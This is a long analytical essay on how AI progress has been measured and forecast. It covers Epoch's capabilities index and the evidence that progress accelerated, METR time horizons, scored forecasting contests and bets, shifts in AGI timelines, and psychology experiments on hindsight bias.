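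Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch used standard measures that penalise the extra flexibility. These still favoured two lines, in one case by odds of about 6 to 1. Epoch also redrew the data at random 2,000 times, and two lines scored better in 80 to 90 percent of the samples, depending on the measure. The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90 percent range is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. With METR's time horizons, Epoch found a speed-up of 40 percent in October 2024.

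The slower line also covers an uneven period. In Epoch's data, the best score rose from 109 in December 2021 to 125.8 in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, but reached only 127.3 with GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. The fast climb and the thirteen months of almost no progress that followed average out at about 8 points a year, so one could also describe the spring of 2024 as the end of a pause. Part of the early climb may be an error, since Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, though it says that leaving those models out does not substantially change its conclusions.

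OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo's April version one day after the fitted break. The index did not exist yet, so people in April 2024 had only a collection of separate test scores, like the judge of Alexander's imaginary AI in year 5. Even with the index, they would have seen a gain of about 1.5 points in thirteen months and might well have concluded that AI was stalling. Epoch's analysis used data up to December 2025, so it established the break about 20 months after it happened.

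Now that the index exists, analysts should be able to find the next change sooner. In simulations, Ho and colleagues reliably detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months. It may take longer with real models. Three months after the break, the faster line was less than 2 points above the slower one, while Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-4o, from May 2024, is more than 6 points wide. By December 2025 the gap had grown to about 12 points, which would be hard to mistake for noise.

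### Testing the curves on later results

A curve can fit old results closely and still predict new ones badly, as the scaling experiments showed. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) therefore judged eight curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured the curve's error on results from the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. The simplest curve was a single straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola like the one that fitted the sizes of Victorian warships.

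Epoch looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index based on a coding test called WeirdML. It found strong evidence of acceleration in the first three. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models began at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise rate of growth. The lines and curves fit past data similarly but give very different forecasts, since two straight lines imply steady progress from now on, while a hyperbola implies continued acceleration.

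A single straight line best predicted the WeirdML results. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their training on these conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. The other three measures consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works especially well. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

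The analysts hid later results from the fitting process, but they already knew what had happened when they chose the eight curves. In the spring of 2024 nobody outside the AI companies could have drawn a separate line for such models, because no company had released a reasoning model. The test is good evidence that progress accelerated on three measures, but not that anyone could have predicted it.

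In September 2026 Epoch repeated the comparison on the ECI with newer data. The best reasoning models had gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, in a nearly straight line, while non-reasoning models had gained about 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. On this measure, progress accelerated once and then stayed steady through the models available by that summer.

### Were reasoning models the cause?

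The acceleration appears to have begun before the release of reasoning models, which are the usual explanation for it. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated date of the break and more than three weeks after the end of Epoch's 90 percent range for that date. Either the estimate is wrong or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

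Epoch's method could easily have dated the change too early, because it required the two lines to meet and so could not represent a sudden jump. In the September 2026 data, the line for reasoning models begins at 137.3, which is 4.7 points above the other line on the same day. Extended backwards, it crosses the other line in early February 2024. A method that forces the lines to meet could therefore place the change months before the first reasoning model, even if reasoning models caused all of it. By the AI Impacts formula, a jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts required.

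But models without reasoning also improved faster after April 2024. Their best score rose by 10 points between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. That is about 11 points a year, compared with less than 2 points in the previous thirteen months. These figures depend on a few models with wide margins of error, but they suggest that reasoning models were not the only cause of the acceleration.

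Epoch treats "reasoning" as shorthand for several changes made within a few months of each other. Developers were using more reinforcement learning, using more computing power for each answer, and training models to write out their reasoning. If they increased reinforcement learning first, that might explain why ordinary models improved before o1-preview. Test scores alone can't separate these causes, and the companies have published little about their training methods.

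### Points and hours have no natural size

Comparing rates in 2023 and 2025 assumes that one ECI point represents the same amount of progress in both years. Unlike a metre, an ECI point has no independently fixed size. In the invented test with a difficulty of 140, the steps from 12 to 50 percent and from 50 to 88 percent each count as 10 points because the formula assumes a symmetrical S-curve. A different curve might fit the scores about as well but make those steps unequal. This would change the distances between models while leaving their order nearly the same.

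Measuring progress in hours leads to odd conclusions if taken literally, though hours may seem more natural than doublings. In the METR data that Epoch used, the time horizon rose from 114 minutes for Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from that November. Those three and a half months would represent more progress than the whole previous history of AI if every minute counted equally, but about a tenth of the progress since GPT-2 in 2019 if every doubling did.

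The same progress can have a different shape on each scale. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every seven months if the ECI rises 8.3 points a year, and about every four months if it rises 15.5. The recent trend is therefore close to a straight line in ECI points but exponential in hours, and we can't determine from the data which is the true shape of progress.

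A sceptic could also argue that the acceleration is an artefact of the tests. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, and reasoning models are best at these tasks. If the new tests also separate models more sharply than the old ones, steady progress would look faster once models were measured on them. The slope in the ECI formula is supposed to correct for this, but it works properly only if scores on every test follow the same kind of S-curve.

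METR's measure could have a similar fault. Its shortest tasks are single steps, while its longer ones require many. A small improvement on single steps becomes a large one on long tasks, as it does for answers in which ten tokens must all be right. The best horizon in METR's data rose from about 9 minutes to 39 minutes during 2024, so models were moving to longer tasks at about the time the trend steepened. The two measures may agree partly because they share this problem.

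Epoch says the ECI is linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It accepts that the number of points gained per year means nothing by itself and that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. But it maintains that a change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress. The sceptic disputes this last claim, because the comparison fails if a point in the 120s represents a different amount of improvement from a point in the 140s.

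The lack of acceleration on WeirdML doesn't settle the matter, because both sides could explain it. The sceptic would expect improvement at a constant rate because WeirdML is a single test that doesn't join old and new material. Epoch would expect the same if developers had not been training models for that kind of test. It seems likely that models began to improve faster at mathematics and programming during 2024, but the estimate that they improved about twice as fast depends heavily on the scale used.

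### GPT-6 Astra as a step and as a leap

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It set a record of 167 on the ECI, but its 2-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, is smaller than the usual margin of error. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to earlier releases, gave 165.3 for that date, so Astra was about six weeks ahead of the trend. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes another broad index, found that Astra tied with Fable 5.1 and cost about 40 percent as much per task.

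Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard test setup on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar game-like environments behave. People can solve all of the environments. The best score for any leading model was 0.50 percent when the test came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 percent in July. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called Astra's performance a "meaningful step change".

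The foundation also tested Astra with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory, which raised the score to 99.9 percent. The 37-point difference between two tests of the same model exceeded the best score of any model two months earlier. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* argues that the setup matters as much as the model. The scoring method also makes progress look more abrupt. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test measures how few actions a model needs, as well as whether it finishes. A model that completes a level with many unnecessary actions may therefore score poorly, then seem to improve suddenly when it becomes efficient.

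Astra was also well ahead of the trend on a time-horizon test that does not let models write out their reasoning before answering. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers' earlier trend, based on data up to April 2026, had projected a horizon of 30 minutes at the end of the decade. If the estimate is right, Astra was several years ahead of the trend on this measure, compared with six weeks on the ECI.

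A broad index averages a large improvement in one ability with small improvements in many others, much as training loss does. Someone who watches only the index could therefore miss a large jump in a dangerous ability.

The next ECI record was further from the trend. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The trend line for reasoning models before Astra predicted about 168 for early November, with a 90 percent range of roughly 164 to 174. The new record was therefore at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend. Epoch has also changed the statistics behind the index, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, so the new score and the old line may not be exactly comparable. By AI Impacts' rule of waiting for two surprising records in a row, it is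 too early to say that a second acceleration has begun.

### When models outgrow the tests

ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in under six months, at least with OpenAI's memory features. When tested without written reasoning, Astra also solved so much of the test that researchers could say with confidence only that its time horizon was between 8 minutes and an hour.

METR has warned since May 2026 that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR needs many tasks that the model often fails, and it has few that are long enough. The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon of 4.8 hours had a range of 1.8 to 20.4 hours.

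METR obtained three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, and did not consider them robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every 89 days, that gap equals more than a year of progress. Nobody could tell whether a trend line ending in such an uncertain point is speeding up or slowing down.

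Longer tasks would help, but METR must find skilled people to spend days on each one. Even with existing tasks, an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR does not test every important model. New tests therefore tend to arrive after the models they are needed to measure. This is less of a problem for the ECI because Epoch can keep adding harder tests, though sceptics can question how each new test is linked to the earlier ones.

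### How high is high enough?

A measured trend can show whether past progress was smooth on a chosen scale, but not how close AI is to a level that would change the world. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day's work in any job, because METR's tasks come from a few technical fields, have clear instructions and suit someone new to the project. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a computer can't score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so the same model could have a horizon of a day in one kind of work and a few minutes in another.

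The ECI is even harder to connect to practical effects. In the same November newsletter, Bogaart and colleagues described a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download and run, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored 152 on the ECI in June 2026, about 10 points below the best model at the time, so GLM-5.3 was probably well behind the frontier. Nobody had identified an ECI score at which a freely available model could attack a browser with more than 200 million users.

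## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Published forecasts with a number and a date are the best record of how people judged AI progress in advance, because forecasters commit to them before anyone knows the result. Researchers who fit curves to old results can try several and keep the best one, and people who recall what they expected often adjust the number. One event rarely proves a probability wrong, but a set of events can. If someone gives ten separate events a 10 percent chance each and seven of them happen, the probabilities were almost certainly too low.

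### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group started a contest to predict the best scores any AI would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters submitted probabilities through Hypermind, a platform that pays them under a scoring rule designed to reward honest estimates. Each test had a $5,000 prize pool.

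The most difficult test was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, on which the best AI scored 6.9 percent at the time. The forecasters predicted 12.7 percent for June 2022 and a little over 50 percent for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much by 2025. He reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the best score in June 2022 was already 50.3 percent. On MMLU, the set of exam questions, the forecasters predicted 57.1 percent and the best score was about 68 percent. Both results were far outside the range they considered likely. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a test of understanding videos, but somewhat slower on a test of recognising images altered to mislead the model.

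Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how widely they could spread their probabilities, so some of them may have seemed more certain than they were. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for an unrestricted forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. The score reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, which means the group had given only about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher.

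The size of the error on MATH depended partly on luck. Google's model Minerva set a new record on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high.

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023, and did much better. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reported that the best MATH score, 69.6 percent, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score at the 66th. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters again badly underestimated the MMLU score. Their median was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods would probably give 74.2.

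He also graded his reasoning. For MATH, he had named most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that later models would learn from more data. Publishing the reasoning behind a forecast lets others check whether the forecaster got the right number for the wrong reasons.

A few people already knew GPT-4's MMLU score while most were still forecasting it. One participant wrote under Steinhardt's post that he had declined to forecast MMLU because he had known the result months before the public did.

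### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise from June to October 2022. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were experts in subjects such as AI or nuclear war. Others were superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events but usually no special knowledge of AI. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that persuaded others. Forecasting ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

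By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
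| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they were not cautious about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but the price was $7.50. The two groups' forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air each year were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

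The XPT forecasters may have underestimated AI progress partly because they underestimated how fast developers would increase spending on training. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their estimates of yearly growth in this spending, which ranged from about 6 to 20 percent, with Epoch AI's range of 34 to 91 percent.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual participant did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend or one that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favours such rules. The rules' success is therefore weak evidence that extending trends could have predicted AI progress, and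 the no-change rule would have failed completely on the MATH benchmark.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on because their theories differ most about the last years before AI transforms the world. A bet on world output, for example, might not be settled until just before then. They eventually made forecasts about AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

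Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the competition could win a gold medal under the usual time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent, which Christiano treated as exactly 16 for scoring. Yudkowsky had originally discussed a public challenge that required the AI to be open source, but his forecast was about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

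Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, with two exceptions. He would count problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement).

They kept score in bits, a measure based on the ratio of the two probabilities:

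Yudkowsky's credit if an AI won gold = log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit

Christiano's credit if none did = log₂(92 ÷ 84) ≈ 0.13 bits

One bit of evidence would lead someone who trusted both equally to trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano accepted this as a natural rule but thought it would also be reasonable to change one's mind much less, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

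In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level results on the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that the company's model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). According to a comment under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question resolved to "yes" and Christiano confirmed the result.

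Yudkowsky therefore won his bit, although he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem did better. None of the models solved problem 6 in 2025, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and less on smooth scaling. It would also raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent. If no AI could solve the hardest problems, he would still raise his estimates, but by less.

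He also wrote that the result would not test whether trends are reliable, because there was almost no trend to extend. He added that it would provide little evidence about fields with strong competition, where he expects gradual progress, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine.

The way AI won makes the result harder to interpret. Wei said that OpenAI had not used a narrow method designed for the task, so the medal might reflect a general improvement in reasoning more than a special effort at mathematics. The results also came in a fairly orderly sequence, with one AI reaching silver-medal standard in 2024, others reaching gold in 2025, and several getting perfect scores in 2026. This is close to the gradual progress Christiano expects, but he had given the gold medal a chance of only one in twelve. His error about the date is weak evidence against his theory of how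 progress unfolds.

### Closer forecasts in 2025

The largest recent set of scored forecasts comes from AI Digest, which asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

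| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
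| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact. The Cybench forecast had the largest error. Some forecasters' explanations suggest this was because they had not extended the existing trend and because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous.

The forecast for revenue was too low by nearly half. Forecasters were given an outdated starting figure, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, but even someone who started from that figure and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. The forecasters expected AI to advance unusually fast, and they still underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also expected the public to be much more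 worried than it was.

### The expert panel and the forecasts for 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking for regular forecasts from a standing panel that includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff from AI companies, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the top AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of problems, the institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

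This apparent jump of five years of expected progress in a few weeks rests on only 15 problems, as a comment under the article points out. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14 percent amounts to about two problems, so the forecasters were off by about three. Five successes in 15 attempts are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from roughly 15 to 58 percent, so the forecast was probably too low, but the size of the error is very uncertain. The test's operators also keep changing the problems, and a later set could be harder.

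The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon looks too low as well. The forecast was for the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time, not METR's usual 50 percent. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, as the institute reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If the record doubled every four months, it would pass the experts' end-of-year forecast about 16 days after that.

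In January 2026, the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, chose five areas and described two tasks in each. She gave AI about an 80 percent chance of achieving one by December and about a 20 percent chance of achieving the other. She scored the forecasts in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics. She had given it an 80 percent chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, and several systems solved all six problems. She had given it a 20 percent chance of producing a paper worthy of a leading mathematics journal. She thinks it had done this in spirit, although it might not yet explain its results well enough to write the paper. In logistics, it was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party without help, and it was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.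 She estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. In January, people whose views she respects had told her that her forecasts were probably too optimistic about AI.

### Dates for AGI

Nobody can yet score most forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but researchers can check whether events are keeping up with the path a forecaster described. The AI Futures Project did this for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The group found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised its estimate to about 75 percent. Either rate is still very fast, but twelve months of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months at the first rate and 16 at the second.

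*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) collects forecasts made by the same individuals over time, so a change in the average can't come from different people answering. The *AI 2027* team moved its dates later during 2025, and two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's dates have since become slightly earlier still. Most other forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier during 2023 and 2024, and later during 2025. Everyone in the collection who changed their date between January and April 2026 made it earlier.

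Metaculus users also moved their date for "weakly general AI" later between 2025 and 2026, a small reversal of a much longer trend toward earlier dates. They used to expect AGI in about 50 years, and Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025 they expected it in about five. In surveys of researchers, the median date for AI that can do every task better than people moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Differences in question wording can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so part of such a change may have nothing to do with AI.

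New evidence should change forecasters' minds, so revising a date is not necessarily a sign of a mistake. But forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it. A long series of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters were slow to learn from the evidence. The reversals of 2025 and 2026 are more like what we would expect from forecasters reacting to surprises.

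### Scores, dates and what they mean

The forecasters in these exercises made three kinds of error. Some misjudged test scores, as on MATH, and others misjudged when a milestone would arrive, as Christiano did with the gold medal. The AI Digest forecasters were nearly right about most tests but misjudged the effects of better scores, and their revenue forecasts were far too low.

Skill in predicting benchmark scores may not help much in predicting their consequences. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted higher scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. For example, Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away, considers benchmark progress a much weaker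 guide to AGI than Lifland does. In the Persuasion Tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute studied this disagreement. They gave eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters hypothetical measurements of how well AI could do AI research, and asked how much progress would then accelerate and what would happen to society. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports that people still disagree substantially about what such measurements imply. If so, even a perfect forecast of the measurements would leave much of the dispute over takeoff unresolved.

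It helps to decide what a result would mean before seeing it. Shortly before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Epoch AI published *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, which tried to separate results that would only cause excitement from results that would reveal something new. Christiano had done the same three years earlier, so we can now check his conclusions as well as the probability he gave.

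### Do experts always underestimate AI?

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect" and that safety measures fall behind as a result. The records support "often", since forecasts were too low for MATH and MMLU in 2022, for all four AI outcomes in the tournament, for Cybench in 2025, and probably for the panel's programming test.

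AI progress has not always been faster than forecast. Resistance to altered images improved more slowly than forecast in 2022, scores on SWE-bench Verified were lower than forecast in 2025, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects and scores predictions about that year, found that most of them overestimated how much AI would improve. It also warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI.

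The accuracy of a forecast therefore depends a lot on who makes it. Superforecasters without special knowledge of AI have mostly underestimated progress, and AI experts in the same tournament underestimated it by less. People who follow AI closely and publish detailed predictions for the next year or two have both overestimated and underestimated it. Steinhardt's improvement between his first and second years suggests that some of the early errors came from lack of practice. Before making his own forecasts, he had seen the contest's forecasts turn out wrong and had spent an hour with his research group working through the likely sources of progress.

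Forecasts of AI's effects outside the tests have not erred in a consistent direction either. The AI Digest forecasters overestimated public concern and underestimated revenue. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. That last error matters most for safety, because many of them had considered the danger and thought it unlikely.

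### How much the records can bear

The results in the tables are not all independent, so the four surprises in AI may amount to one or two surprises about language models. The record scores on both MATH and MMLU in June 2023 came from versions of GPT-4, so a forecaster who misjudged GPT-4 could have been wrong about both. A single improvement in mathematical reasoning could likewise raise scores on both MATH and the Olympiad.

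The questions can also change or turn out to be faulty. Scores on SWE-bench Verified stopped near 80 percent, and the forecast of 88 percent may have been too high partly because the test was broken. An OpenAI audit published in February 2026 examined 138 of the test's 500 problems, those that models often failed, and found that at least 59 percent of them, or about 16 percent of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI had been puzzled by the plateau and doubted that faulty problems were the cause. AI Digest had asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion risk, but OpenAI removed the category before anyone could score the answer. The result can also depend on a contest's rules. GPT-4 with a tool for running code reached 84.3 percent on MATH within weeks of the June 2023 deadline, but the contest didn't allow calculators.

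Organisers also choose questions they can score. Cotra notes that she picked her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that this also makes them easier for AI. Developers can train a model on problems with checkable answers, but a task like planning a wedding has no answer key. Scored forecasts may therefore exaggerate how often AI does better than people expect.

Forecasting questions about AGI itself have to rely on somebody's opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of its members will agree that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median date is 2050. In the Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave a 9 percent chance.

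## How knowing the outcome changes judgement

Christiano published an estimate of 8 percent for an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025, so he cannot now claim that he expected it. Most people who follow AI publish no estimates. When they call a past step obvious or a past warning overblown, they rely on memory and on a guess about what they would have thought at the time. Psychologists have tested such memories and guesses since the 1970s, and most experiments have found hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more foreseeable than it was.

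### A war in Nepal

The founding experiment appears in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Baruch Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas were few but brave, and they knew the mountains, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains. One group read only this. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence giving one of four possible endings as the true one, so three of those groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been in the light of the passage. These are the average answers from 100 students in Jerusalem:

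| Ending | Students who knew no ending | Students who believed this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students and three other events, a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. This gave him 24 comparisons like the four in the table. In all 24, people who believed an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than people who didn't know the outcome did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The odds they gave were about double, and the increase was proportionally largest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely.

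The students also rated the importance of each fact in the passage on a scale of one to seven. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated it 5.8 on average, compared with 4.3 among those who knew no ending and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. This matters for choosing a metric for AI progress, because it suggests that people who look back find the important evidence easy to pick out and don't realise that knowing the ending helped them.

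Raising a probability after learning the outcome can be reasonable. Suppose you draw four balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of colours, and two are red and two are blue. If the fifth is blue, you should think the chance of blue was somewhat higher than 50 percent. The students might likewise have learned something about colonial wars from how the war ended.

In his second experiment, Fischhoff dealt with this objection by telling 80 students an ending and asking them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. They still rated the ending 9.2 points higher, on average, than people who didn't know it. In a third experiment, 94 students estimated the answers of other students who did not know the ending. Knowing an ending raised those estimates by 8.7 points. The students apparently had not noticed how much the ending had changed their view, or could not undo the change when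 asked.

### Nixon's journeys

Unlike the students in those experiments, the participants in *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) had earlier opinions to remember. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students estimated the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates, and then to say which events they believed had happened.

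For events they thought had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. The share was 67 percent two weeks after the forecast and 84 percent after three to six months. For events they thought had not happened, only 57 percent mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is not clearly different from chance.

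These errors made the past look less surprising. Students believed that 10 percent of the events they had originally called impossible had happened, as had 16 percent of those they had given a 5 percent chance. But in the forecasts they remembered making, almost nothing with a probability below 30 percent had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth describe how this could prevent someone from learning. A person gives an event a 30 percent chance, is unprepared when it happens, and later remembers having said 50. They resolve to be ready for anything with a 50 percent chance, and are unprepared again when another event they rated at 30 happens.

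The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence discusses this experiment in a text for intelligence analysts and remarks that analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by the events they follow.

### How large the effect is

Two reviews have combined the results of many experiments. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, covered 122 studies and found a small average effect, with a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and giving it a higher probability. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, covered 95 studies and found an average of 0.39 on a different scale:

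effect size d = (average with the outcome − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of those who don't. The two reviews agree fairly closely, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 when the groups are equal in size.

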